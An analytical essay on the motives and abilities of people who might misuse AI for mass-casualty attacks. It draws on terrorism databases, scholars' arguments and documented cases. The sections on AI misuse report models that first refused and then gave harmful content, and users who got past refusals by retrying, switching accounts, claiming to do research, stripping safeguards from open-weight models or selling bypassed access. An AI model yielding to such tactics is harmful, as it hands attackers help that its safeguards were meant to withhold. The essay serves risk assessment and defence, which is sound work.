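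A former graduate student in biology ran Aum's biological programme. Over several years, members released what they hoped were deadly bacteria or toxins in and around Tokyo, with no known victims. Righetti gives poor laboratory conditions as a plausible reason and adds that the group's attempts at spraying also failed. Aum's chemists were more successful, producing nerve gas that killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and injured thousands.

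Aum's scientists had trained for ordinary careers before they joined. The movement then gave them a motive to kill and separated them from the colleagues and relatives who might have talked them out of it. Amodei's account of the stable professional leaves out the possibility that a group could recruit trained people who have no wish to kill and then persuade them to.

Aum's failure in biology supports a different part of his argument. The group had several years, a great deal of money and a staff of science graduates, but it seems to have lacked people with experience of the particular work. If the FBI was right about Ivins, one anthrax specialist killed more people with a biological agent than all of Aum did. Aum's members were experts in the everyday sense but closer to novices in much of the biological work, so "scientifically trained" is too broad a category for judging who could carry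 out such an attack.

### Counts of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots

The most detailed public count of plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons is the University of Maryland's Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Database. Righetti used it to work out how often people who tried to obtain such a weapon succeeded.

| Attempts to obtain a weapon | Number | Successful | Share |
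|---|---|---|---|
| All | 581 | 263 | 45% |
| By individuals | 82 | 21 | 26% |
| Biological | 130 | 26 | 20% |
| Biological, by individuals | 48 | 10 | 21% |

Excluding those by individuals, 48% of attempts succeeded (242 of 499), about twice the rate for people acting alone. This fits the idea that organisations select and combine skills. With biological agents, however, individuals and everyone else each succeeded about a fifth of the time (10 of 48 attempts and 16 of 82). The numbers are small, but like Aum's failure they suggest that belonging to a group did little to solve the problems of biological work.

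Righetti thinks the database probably overstates success, because quietly abandoned attempts are less likely to come to light than ones that produced a weapon. The table also counts an attempt as successful if someone obtained an agent, even if the agent was unsuitable for killing large numbers of people or the person never used it.

Actual attacks are much rarer. The Global Terrorism Database, which covers about fifty years, lists 36 biological attacks among 209,706 attacks, or about 0.02%. They killed about nine people in total, an average of 0.25 per attack, and at least half killed nobody. These figures show that biological terrorism has been rare and mostly ineffective, but not whether people lacked the motive or the ability, since either would keep the count low.

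Neither set of totals shows how educated the plotters were. Righetti looked at 13 cases from the CBRN database in which people pursued biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and about half of those people appear to have had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Only about one in eleven people in the pool of possible attackers he uses for his estimates has that much scientific education. Graduates in these subjects are heavily over-represented, though 13 cases is very few. One reason may be that trained people who turn violent are more likely to think of biology and to believe they could make it work. Righetti accepts this reasoning, and he assumes in his model that biologists with doctorates attempt attacks at ten times the rate of people with only a bachelor's degree in science. This assumption is the opposite of what Amodei's argument suggests, but it also rests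 largely on judgement.

### Why the record can mislead

Databases mostly contain people who attempted an attack and came to public notice. Suppose 1,000 untrained people try a difficult attack and 1% succeed, while 100 trained people try it and 20% succeed. That makes 10 successful untrained attackers and 20 successful trained ones. Someone who studied only the successes would find that two-thirds of the attackers were trained, although only one in eleven of those who tried was.

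Berrebi initially estimated that 55% of Palestinian suicide bombers had some higher education, but his later work with Benmelech put the figure at 18%. Benmelech and Berrebi suspect that much of the difference arose because the earlier sample left out bombers who failed, were stopped or killed nobody else, and these bombers tended to be less educated. The earlier data also covered different years, when organisations may have been choosier about bombers.

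Many people with a motive never appear in the public record. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some of the specialists he consulted believed that more than ten people a year intended to use it. If they are right, the public count misses more than 95% of these people, and nobody knows how educated they are.

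A motive can also come before the skill. Benmelech and Berrebi note that at least seven of the 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 had formal flight training. Those who flew the planes had learned to do so for the attack, so their training isn't evidence that pilots are unusually likely to become terrorists. Kaczynski also learned to use explosives for his attacks. Researchers can't tell whether training restrains people unless they know whether the motive came before or after it, and few records include that.

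It is easy to credit an attacker's education with danger that came from access. Ivins had a doctorate, but he also had anthrax, a suitable laboratory and a job that explained why he was using them. A technician without a doctorate might have had all three, and an equally qualified biologist at an ordinary university would have had none. Because such laboratories mostly employ highly educated people, a simple count of attackers by education will overstate its effect. Airline pilots who deliberately crash their planes are similarly deadly because they are already in the cockpit. An AI model can't supply anthrax spores or a place in the cockpit, so these cases are a poor guide to what an outsider with a model could do.

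### Which abilities go with violence

Education is associated with more violence in some organised movements, especially in the Middle East, as is engineering training among Islamists in particular. The way the organisations chose recruits could explain much of the link with education, so that link doesn't show that educated people were more willing to kill. Recruitment explains less of the link with engineering, because the groups don't seem to have chosen engineers for their skills. Among Western jihadists and the far right, the people who turned to violence generally had little education. Medical and scientific training may be associated with less violence, but the best evidence for this comes from comparing militants with members of lawful Islamist parties.

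Even if Ivins is counted as guilty, there are too few cases to show a correlation in either direction between motive and advanced training in biology, the ability that matters most to Amodei's argument. If he was the only biologist with a doctorate to carry out a biological attack in the past 25 years, standard statistical methods put the expected number of such attackers in a period of that length anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6.

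## Whether people with a motive would choose such an attack

If AI makes advanced training less necessary, the danger depends more on people who already want to kill and whether they would choose this kind of attack. Someone who wants to kill may not want to kill as many people as possible, and someone who does may still be unwilling to spend months on an unfamiliar method.

The United States has 50 to 80 homicides a year per million people. Righetti's estimates of how many people would try to make a virus as a weapon are thousands of times lower, at about 0.03 per million a year among people with a science degree but no doctorate in laboratory biology, and about 0.01 per million among people without a science degree. He counts someone as trying only if they put in at least a month of work.

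Righetti had no direct count of people who would choose such an attack. He found about two cases in thirty years in which science graduates pursued other weapons and might plausibly have switched to a virus. He also judged that epidemic terrorism is probably more than ten times rarer than mass shootings, serial killings, plots against US presidents or suicides by airline pilots. His 90% range for science graduates is 0.003 to 0.3 per million. He expects this to be one of the hardest numbers in his model to improve, though governments may hold private information that would help.

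### Amodei's objection to his own argument

Violent loners with capable AI may not want to use it for a biological attack. Amodei considers this the best objection to his fear of such people, and says critics rarely raise it. He says a biological attack could easily infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't fit the military-style fantasies of many violent people. It could also take months, even with a model explaining each step, and most disturbed people may not have the patience. Transformer similarly asks whether the average American mass shooter, a man in his mid-thirties with no special expertise, would use a biological weapon instead of bullets.

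Organised groups have shown some reluctance to use contagious diseases. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which don't spread from person to person as Ebola does. A contagious disease would also kill the people a movement claims to defend. This matters less to lone actors, who may not claim to defend anyone.

Amodei calls all this "very flimsy protection". He says that the motives of disturbed people can change for any reason or none, and that ideological terrorists will put great time and effort into an attack, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 did. Advances in biology might also make attacks easier to aim, which would attract people who want to kill a particular group. He also expects that someone will eventually want to kill as many people as possible, a motive that "only has to materialize once" and would favour a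 biological attack.

The hijackers are a weak example for his main case, which concerns loners. An organisation chose the hijackers, paid for their training and kept them to a plan. According to the official inquiry that Righetti cites, even al-Qaeda was at first sceptical of using several aircraft because of the plan's scale and complexity. A motivated person may also fail. If each serious attempt has a 2% chance of success, fifty attempts would produce one expected success. Amodei's last reply becomes stronger as models raise that chance.

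### Why terrorists kill fewer people than they could

In *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that most terrorists aren't trying to kill as many people as possible. He cites a database of more than 19,000 attacks between 1968 and 2004, only 35% of which injured anyone. Individuals with no organisation behind them, and often with little preparation, have killed between 50 and 90 people. Terrorist groups with money and years to plan usually kill far fewer, although simpler and deadlier methods are well known. Gwern concludes that these groups are either stupid or want something else more than deaths, and he doubts that stupidity could explain so many groups over so long a time.

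Attackers may want attention, which would make a spectacular attack worth more to them than a deadly one. Gwern thinks this explanation is incomplete, because a long series of small, unpredictable attacks would frighten people more than a spectacular one. He recalls the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, as at least doubling the fear that followed 11 September.

Gwern prefers a social explanation, which he sets out in *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*. Of 648 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2006, only 4% obtained their strategic demands. Drawing on the political scientist Max Abrahms, he adds that groups reject compromises that would give them much of what they ask for, fight rivals with identical programmes, and carry on after their grievances have been settled. This is odd behaviour for people pursuing a political goal, but it makes sense if members mainly want friendship,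 status and belonging. Long, dull and solitary work on an attack would provide none of these, however many people the attack killed.

If Gwern is right, most terrorists could already kill more people than they do, so a model that increased their ability would change little. But his social explanation fits lone actors, the people Amodei fears, least well, because they have no comrades to impress. The lone killers in Gwern's comparison killed many people, but most of them used whatever was quick and close to hand, which supports the objection about patience rather than the social explanation.

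The security expert Bruce Schneier came to a related conclusion from a contest he ran on his blog in April 2006. He asked readers to invent unlikely but plausible terrorist plots for 20 to 30 unskilled attackers with about $500,000. The post had 580 comments within about three weeks. In *Movie Plot Threat Contest*, he concluded that good ideas for attacks "are a dime a dozen" and that it is harder to find willing recruits, coordinate them and carry out the plan. In *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks?* (2010), he added that terrorists are far rarer than political rhetoric suggested. He also described terrorism as a publicity stunt aimed at victims and potential supporters, in which killing is the tactic rather than the goal.

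Gwern and Schneier agree that there are more possible attacks than people willing to carry them out. Gwern thinks very destructive attacks are easy and people mostly don't want to make them, while Schneier thinks execution is harder than it looks, at least for groups, because a conspiracy has many ways to fail. A model that let one person do the work of several would remove some of this difficulty, since that person would have fewer people to recruit and keep quiet.

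A reader used Schneier's contest against *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, arguing that anyone who wanted to maximise damage could already do so without biology. The post's author agreed that potential bioterrorists are few and that this greatly reduces the risk, but replied that his estimate requires only a small number of slightly competent attempts by people who care how many they kill. The contest can't rule out that a few such people exist. Most easy attacks also kill dozens of people at most, so we can infer little from their rarity about someone who wants to kill millions and regards dozens of deaths as pointless.

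### People who want humanity destroyed

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that tools for home biology might one day let anybody with basic training kill millions. He argues that people and their circumstances vary so much that, for any action, however immoral or self-defeating, some fraction of humanity would choose it. He calls the few people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". He argues that this group makes devastation extremely likely if a technology is destructive and easy enough to use and governments can't reliably stop individuals from using it.

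Like Sotos's calculation, Bostrom's argument multiplies the number of able people by the fraction who would act, so any fraction above zero becomes unsafe once enough people have access. But his reasoning establishes at most that the fraction isn't zero. It could be one in ten million, which would be about 800 of the world's eight billion people, or one in ten billion, which would be about one person. The fraction may also change. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in a reply to Bostrom, proposes shrinking it by drawing people out of extremist movements.

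The philosopher Émile Torres has tried to describe who might choose such an attack. In *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016), Torres compares two worlds. In the first, nearly everyone has access to many weapons capable of destroying the world. In the second, there is only one such weapon, and a quarter of the population has access to it. The first world is safer if nobody in it would ever use the weapons and many people in the second would, even though the second looks safer when only the technology is considered.

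Torres's early work grouped such people by motive. *Who shapes global risk*, which summarizes this work, describes believers who think a catastrophe will bring about a better world. Its example is James Ellison, who led an American far-right militia and expected Christ to return only after an apocalyptic race war. The militia achieved little. Another category is people whose moral theory seems to favour extinction. For instance, some negative utilitarians care so much more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness that a world without anyone in it could look better to them.

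In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres instead separates four goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting a global or apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. People with the same motive may have different goals, and the goal affects the choice of weapon. Ellison wanted one race to fight the others, so a disease that killed all of them would not have suited his goal. Someone who wanted extinction would not care that a disease is hard to aim, but would have little use for one that left most people alive.

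Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting engineered pandemics and blogs as jefftk, uses this last point to question whether past attacks are a good guide to future ones. In *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (2023), he accepts that small groups have killed few people compared with other disasters. The deadliest attack killed about 3,000, while a dam failure in 1975 killed at least 25,000. But he expects better technology to attract a different kind of attacker. Someone who believes that the planet would be better off without humans, or that extinction would end suffering, may see killing a thousand people as cruel and useless. Such people would not attack until they thought they could kill everyone, so they would not appear in the record of past attacks. Kaufman stresses that these views are uncommon and that even most radical environmentalists would consider extinction a disaster. He worries because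 he thinks they are more common among serious, technically minded people, some of whom could work carefully in secret for years.

One of several readers who objected thought Kaufman had not shown that a disease could kill everyone, which is much harder than killing 95% of people. The reader added that focusing on extinction draws attention to deranged outsiders and away from large institutions, which are more likely to kill millions, by accident or on purpose. The reader also argued that the number of attackers depends on the resources an attack requires. There may be no willing attackers if it needs an institution, and very few if it needs a small organised group. The world would have a serious problem only if one person could do it on a whim. Kaufman replied that without better defences, one smart and fairly dedicated person would eventually be enough.

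Another reader pointed to Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letters, and said experts with laboratory access are a greater danger than novices with AI. Kaufman agreed that this was true in 2023 but feared it would change as biology became easier. A third reader argued that police and DNA suppliers would have the same open-weight models as attackers. Kaufman answered that biology currently favours the attacker and that suppliers were not obliged to screen orders.

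Kaufman's argument shows that the lack of past attempts is weak evidence against the existence of people who want extinction, but it doesn't establish that there are many of them, since the record would look the same if there were none. Righetti roughly estimated between 0.00002 and 0.01 attempts per million people a year, based on how many people hold one of three ideologies of this kind and the share of people with other extreme beliefs who act on them violently. He treats this as a minimum because people can have other reasons to try to cause an epidemic.

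### How long people keep trying

Some of those who start will soon give up. Righetti estimates that of the people who would put a month into making a biological weapon, about a third would put in three months and about one in twelve would put in a year. His figures follow a simple rule, in which half of the remaining people drop out each time the required effort doubles:

share still trying after *m* months ≈ 1 ÷ *m*

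The table compares his estimates with two sets of real plots that the researcher Rose Hadshar coded from public reports.

| Effort | Righetti's estimate | His 90% range | 13 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear plots | Lone-actor plots since 2001, mostly with explosives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 32% | 20–60% | at least 46% | at least 67% |
| 6 months | 16% | 7–40% | at least 38% | at least 33% |
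| 12 months | 8% | 2–30% | at least 23% | at least 7% |
| 24 months | 4% | 1–20% | at least 8% | at least 7% |

Most of the real plotters persisted longer than Righetti's estimate, and their recorded durations are minimums because arrests ended many of the plots. But people who lose interest after a few weeks seldom get into a database, so recorded plotters are probably more persistent than unrecorded ones. People drawn to biological weapons may also be unusually determined from the start.

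Righetti also used studies of how lone attackers in North America and Europe prepared, and judged how much effort each kind of preparation would take. About half of the attackers did something as demanding as weapons training, and about a quarter did something as demanding as raising money. In a survey, biosecurity specialists and experienced forecasters expected 5% to 8% of would-be attackers to persist for a year. As a check, he looked at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and online courses. These are poor stand-ins for terrorism, but people drop out of them in a roughly similar pattern. The evidence supports a steep decline in effort but doesn't establish its exact rate.

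Combining these estimates shows that far fewer people would persist with an attempt than start one. Righetti's pool contains about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million others with science degrees and 200 million people without a science degree, all with enough money to try. Under his estimates of current attempt rates, about 2.6 people a year would spend at least a month on an attempt, and three-quarters of them would have no science degree. Only about one person every five years would still be working after twelve months, and most of those who persisted would fail.

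This protection depends on how long the work takes. In Righetti's example, eight people will work for one month and two will work for three. If one month allows a single try with a 10% chance of success, and three months allow enough tries for a 50% chance, the expected number of successes is 1.8. If AI lets people fit three months of tries into one, all ten have a 50% chance and the expected number rises to five, even though none of them has become more patient or more violent. By the same rule, cutting a task from twelve months to one would multiply the number of people willing to finish it by twelve.

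### How the attempt rate could rise

Attempts may also become more common because people copy one another. Righetti reports that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, and that people with no link to a group carried out about half of them. Some studies find that media coverage of suicides and mass shootings leads to more of both. Gwern describes a 2018 food-tampering scare in Australia in which copycats may have caused most of the incidents. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* suggests that AI-assisted bioterrorism could spread this way if a few early incidents attracted heavy coverage. Even a failed attempt could give violent people an idea they hadn't seriously considered.

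Experience so far is mildly reassuring. COVID-19 showed the world how much harm an epidemic can do, yet it doesn't seem to have made al-Qaeda or ISIS more interested in biological weapons. But a natural outbreak gives people no attacker to imitate, and lone actors may respond differently from organisations that need to keep their supporters.

Many terrorists hold back because they need supporters. Schneier argues that an attack has to impress the people who might fund or join the group, so killing them along with everyone else would defeat its purpose. Someone who values violence for its own sake has no supporters to alienate and no demands for a government to meet. If such ideologies spread, the reasons that made contagious weapons unattractive to al-Qaeda would apply to fewer attackers. Some of these attackers might still find months of laboratory work far less appealing than a shooting.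 Others might be drawn to a biological attack because one on that scale would be unprecedented and certain to shock.

People may also try more often once they believe they can succeed. In Righetti's comparison, someone who expects a weapon to take three months, with a 20% chance of success, has much more reason to begin than someone who expects it to take a year, with a 1% chance. He therefore doubles the attempt rate for everyone without a doctorate in laboratory biology when he models an AI system that can coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning. The doubling is a judgement rather than a measurement. Because attempts depend on what people believe about their chances, an exaggerated account of what a model can do might also encourage attempts that are unlikely to work.

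### What a low attempt rate protects against

A low attempt rate gives good protection as long as few people are able to carry out an attack. The table shows the average time between attempts by people who are able to, at two constant attempt rates. The lower rate is Righetti's current estimate for people without a science degree.

| People able to carry out the attack | 0.01 attempts per million people a year | 0.1 attempts per million people a year |
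|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 years | 100 years |
| 1 million | 100 years | 10 years |
| 10 million | 10 years | 1 year |
| 100 million | 1 year | 5 weeks |

In the first column, an attempt goes from unlikely in a lifetime at the top to likely every year at the bottom, because more people are able to make one while motive stays equally rare. The chance may rise less steeply in practice, because the people who gain the ability last may be the least inclined to use it. In Righetti's model, AI coaching increases the number of able people about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance that a lone actor causes an epidemic rises about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, because most of the newly able people belong to groups that he thinks are less likely to try.

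A low rate of attacks doesn't limit how many people each one kills, and it doesn't rule out several attempts close together. If attempts come in waves, an average of one every ten years could mean thirty years with none and then three in a few months, and the quiet years would make the rate look lower than it was. A developer that publishes a model's weights has to allow for such a wave before release, because it can't tighten the safeguards once a publicised attack attracts imitators.

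## What is known about people who have misused AI

Known cases of AI misuse are better evidence about misusers than estimates of how many there might be. Most of the publicly known violent misusers used hosted models to help prepare shootings, stabbings or bombings. Hackers and fraudsters have done more with AI, and some probably could not have done what they did without it. No one is publicly known to have used AI to kill large numbers of people with a biological or chemical weapon.

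### Counts of AI-assisted violence

The broadest public count comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorists' use of the internet. Its press release *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) says that by July 2026 the group had recorded more than 30 public cases in which somebody used AI as an operational assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools, and the group links them to more than 70 deaths. Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*, a Czech news report from November 2026, gives the same totals.

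The link between AI and these deaths may be weak. If an attacker asked a chatbot for advice before killing people, the total can include those deaths even if the attack would have gone the same way without the advice.

In *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. In late August 2026, Montreal police arrested a teenager who they say may have used AI to plan an attack on a school.

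*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) reported a steep rise in AI-assisted plots, but that does not necessarily mean there were more plots overall. Suppose 100 people plan attacks every year. If 10 use chatbots one year and 40 the next because chatbots have become more popular, AI-assisted plots quadruple while the total stays the same. None of these counts includes how often similar people fail or succeed without AI, which would settle the matter.

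### Lone attackers and small cells

On 1 January 2025 a serving soldier in the US Army's special forces blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He was the only person who died. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* reports that police called it the first known incident of somebody using ChatGPT to build an explosive device. He had years of military training. He left notes describing the explosion as a wake-up call to the country, and he doesn't seem to have wanted to kill as many people as possible.

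Indian investigators describe a more deliberate attempt to kill. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda researched bomb-making with ChatGPT before a deadly explosion at the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025. Several of the accused were doctors, but medical training doesn't teach bomb-making, so they were educated novices. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, adds that the main accused reportedly also learned from YouTube. The case shows that a motivated group turned to a chatbot for technical help, but it doesn't show that the group needed that help.

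In other cases the attack took no technical skill. A 16-year-old who stabbed people at a Finnish school in May 2025 had used ChatGPT for his manifesto, according to the German broadcaster DW. The person who carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, in which eight people died, had allegedly consulted ChatGPT beforehand. People can carry out knife attacks without help from an AI model, and school shootings were common long before chatbots.

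A chatbot might still affect motive in such cases. CSIS suggests that chatbots can validate a person's grievances and encourage commitment over long periods, especially if the person is isolated. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle, where he was carrying a crossbow. He had told a chatbot he treated as a girlfriend about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth. If conversations like his make people more likely to act, AI raises the rate of attempts as well as their chance of success. CSIS cautions that most isolated people never become terrorists, and it is hard to show that a chatbot caused an intention the person may already have had.

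The Canadian case also shows how much a developer can do with a hosted model. Novinky.cz reports that OpenAI had blocked the attacker's account eight months before the shooting but had not told the police. The company had noticed a dangerous user and acted, which the developer of an open-weight model usually can't do. But after the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that the attacker had a second ChatGPT account despite the ban. A ban also doesn't remove the motive, and a school shooting doesn't require help from AI.

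### AI units in Boko Haram

The most detailed evidence about an organised group comes from Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that the interviewees came from both of the group's main factions, one of them aligned with Islamic State. According to ADF Magazine, a military publication about Africa, they included mid-level commanders and technical specialists.

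The former members said both factions had set up specialist AI units, which put commanders' questions to the models, turned the answers into advice and managed paid subscriptions on several platforms. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools. Foreign jihadists had come to the camps to teach selected commanders, and one session was reportedly attended by 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The units used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Some of the companies behind these tools also publish open weights, but the accounts and subscriptions indicate that Boko Haram mostly used hosted versions.

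The models sometimes refused to help with weapons and attack planning. Trained users tried again, asked their foreign contacts for advice or moved to another account. Juelich didn't test whether the same methods would defeat the newest safeguards.

Interviewees credited AI with more powerful explosives and better tactics. One former fighter said the group once lost 60 of the 200 men it sent on an attack, and learned with AI's help that sending only 20 sometimes made sense. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes one faction using AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen men died in training and eight made the jump.

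Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's results, and Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that she calls for further research because of the study's limits. A group fighting a long war also learns from experience, so former members may credit AI with improvements that would have come anyway. The interviews are still unusually good evidence of who uses AI inside such a group, because earlier researchers had mostly relied on what jihadists posted online. In France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, says the interviews support what his own research had begun to find.

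Boko Haram's members had the motive and practical experience to kill before they had AI, and the models seem to have made them more efficient. Some interviewees said that the group had considered mass-casualty weapons in the past, but its use of AI has stayed conventional. If hosted models already give a group this kind of help, an open-weight model of similar ability adds little risk of conventional attacks. It could add more risk in biology, where the developers of hosted models have concentrated their safeguards.

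### Paid hackers and fraudsters

Amodei argues that trained people have a lot to lose from violence and little to gain. Computer crime, however, can provide a living for people with the skill to commit it. Governments pay hackers to spy, and criminals keep the ransoms they collect. Someone who doesn't want to hurt anybody may still steal a company's records for $100,000. Most people who can break into a network do so legally, for firms that test security, but plenty of skilled people already have a reason to attack.

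In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The company estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The hackers were skilled and well funded, so the model mainly saved them labour. Claude gave North Korean operatives something closer to a new ability. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described how they used it to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies, earning money for their government, when they seemed unable to write basic code or professional English without it.

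Google's November 2025 threat report described one of the few documented cases involving an open-weight model. A Russian military hacking group had used malicious software against Ukraine that sent requests to Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model running on Hugging Face's servers. Qwen wrote simple commands that the hackers could have written themselves, so it probably made little difference to what they achieved. Investigators could identify the model because the software contacted an outside company. They might have learned much less if the group had run Qwen on its own machines.

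**Criminals.** Anthropic's August report also described one person who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health and emergency services, and had demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. An attack of that size would normally take a team. *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* (Neves, 2026) describes a small group that used Claude and ChatGPT to help steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government records, a theft that came to light in February 2026. The hackers had no state backing, and although they knew something about security, researchers considered them relatively unskilled. They used the models to find weaknesses, get past defences and build tools. This case is among the strongest evidence here that AI let people do something beyond their own ability.

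People with very little skill can buy tools and access from other misusers. Anthropic described a British seller of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, who appeared unable to write it without Claude. He charged between $400 and $1,200, and his customers needed even less skill than he did. Neves describes a group Microsoft calls Storm-2139, which used stolen credentials to get into Microsoft's hosted AI service, bypassed its safeguards and sold the access with instructions. One capable misuser can therefore supply many incapable ones, which is missed in estimates that treat every misuser as working alone.

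Some company reports found less change. In October 2025 OpenAI concluded that the groups it had banned were mostly adding AI to their existing methods to work faster. Google had reached a similar conclusion in January 2025 after studying how hackers linked to more than 20 governments used its Gemini model. Both companies were judging models much weaker at hacking than those of late 2026, so their conclusions are a poor guide to what misusers can do now. Neves cites the security firm CrowdStrike, which found an 89% rise in attacks by AI-enabled adversaries in 2025 and thought that criminals with modest resources benefited most. Like the count of terrorist plots, that figure doesn't separate the effect of AI from its growing popularity.

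The desire for money also limits how much damage these people want to do. A gang that extorts hospitals needs victims who can still pay, and a thief who sells government records has no reason to shut down the electricity supply. Governments sometimes do want to disable essential services, but they have to expect retaliation. The cyber cases show that many people have both the ability and a motive to steal or spy, but they are weaker evidence about people who would use the same ability to do as much damage as possible.

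### Where hackers and violent extremists meet

Neves describes the Com, a loose online network of cybercriminals and violent groups, some of which blackmail victims with sexual images. Members of Scattered Spider and LAPSUS$, two of the most successful cybercrime groups, also belong to groups that promote violence for its own sake. Neves reports that at least 5,040 victims, including organisations, were harmed or killed in cases connected with the Com over five years, and thinks the true number is much higher.

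People in the Com sell AI tools to one another. Neves found sellers in its violent channels advertising tools that search databases for victims, reveal people's private details or control malicious software on someone else's computer. The developers were often members, so they shared at least some of their customers' aims. Extremists in general still lag far behind cybercriminals in using AI, but this market gives them a way to catch up without learning the technical skills.

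Scientists usually train among colleagues who would disapprove of violence, but a teenager who learns to hack in the Com learns from people who admire cruelty. Such teenagers could become more drawn to destruction as they become more skilled, the opposite of what Amodei expects among biologists. The known harm is mostly blackmail, harassment and abuse, which gives little sign of how many members would attack a power grid or a hospital if they could.

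### What models agree to do

Tech Against Terrorism tested how readily AI models would help terrorists. It sent almost 2,500 requests, based on real terrorist uses, to 27 models and compared the answers with what a web search would easily find. About a third of the answers gave usable help beyond what such a search would find. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and in another 15% of cases they began by refusing but then provided the content.

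Two of the 27 models were open-weight models whose safeguards other people had removed. One complied with 89% of requests and the other with all of them. Among models with their safeguards intact, the group found that being open or closed did not distinguish the safe models from the unsafe ones. Anthropic's hosted Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. However, only four of the 27 models were closed, too few for a firm comparison. Falcon3's result applies only to the version its developer published, since anyone can alter a copy.

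The models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose, and with 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be doing research. People who intend harm have reason to lie about it, so the higher figure is probably closer to what they would experience. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or getting firearms.

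The test put less pressure on the models than a determined person would. Each request was a single question in English with no follow-up, and the test covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on the group's list. But the test may also exaggerate the danger, because it graded written answers. Nobody tried to use them to carry out an attack, and someone with a correct answer may still be unable to do so.

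CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported a larger test by the same group in October 2026. It covered more than 130 models, and three in five failed. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. A model that gave such an answer once in every 200 requests, on average, would have a 63% chance of failing a test with 200 such requests. A strict standard makes sense because misusers can keep asking, but the result doesn't mean that three in five models usually help terrorists.

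### How terrorism scholars read the evidence

Sceptical scholars think AI makes terrorists more efficient without changing what they can do. Terrorists have generally preferred cheap, reliable tools, and earlier fears that they would cause disasters by hacking have not so far come true. Broekaert and Clarke, who study how Islamic State innovates, describe a theory by Audrey Kurth Cronin, a historian of terrorism and technology. She argues that violent extremists adopt new technology when it is cheap, easy to use, easy to hide and already on sale to the public.

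CSIS expects AI to make less skilled attackers modestly more competent, but doesn't expect a great increase in sophisticated attacks. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and a group that tries a new weapon risks wasting scarce money if it fails. Even propagandists have been slow to adopt AI. The research network GNET cites an analysis of posts on X by British far-right groups and personalities in early 2025, which found AI-generated content in only about 2% of them.

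Other writers think AI is giving violent people more of the knowledge they need to do what they want. In the Breaking Defense article, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, compares pairs of attacks. The Boston Marathon bombers killed 5 people, and the Oklahoma City bombers killed 168. Attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino and 130 in Paris. Brobst attributes the difference within each pair largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI could improve. If he is right, the danger is that ordinary attacks will become much deadlier, and developers have paid too much attention to biology.

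The comparison is less convincing than it looks. Brobst notes that the Oklahoma City bombers drew on military training, which gave them practice as well as information. The Paris attackers had an organisation behind them. CSIS observes that many attacks fail because the attacker panics, lacks experience or makes practical mistakes, and it doubts that a model can remove these problems. Brobst also blames failure on incompetence and poor logistics, but he expects better information to overcome much of both. They disagree partly about how much of an attacker's skill comes from practice.

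*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) accepts that AI appears to be lowering the knowledge barrier to catastrophic terrorism, but says that success also depends on overcoming material and organisational barriers. The paper raises concerns about wars between smaller powers and armed groups because such wars produce radicalised people with operational experience. These people would already have the nerve and discipline that a lone novice lacks, and a model could give them technical knowledge. Boko Haram fits this description more closely than any of the lone attackers do.

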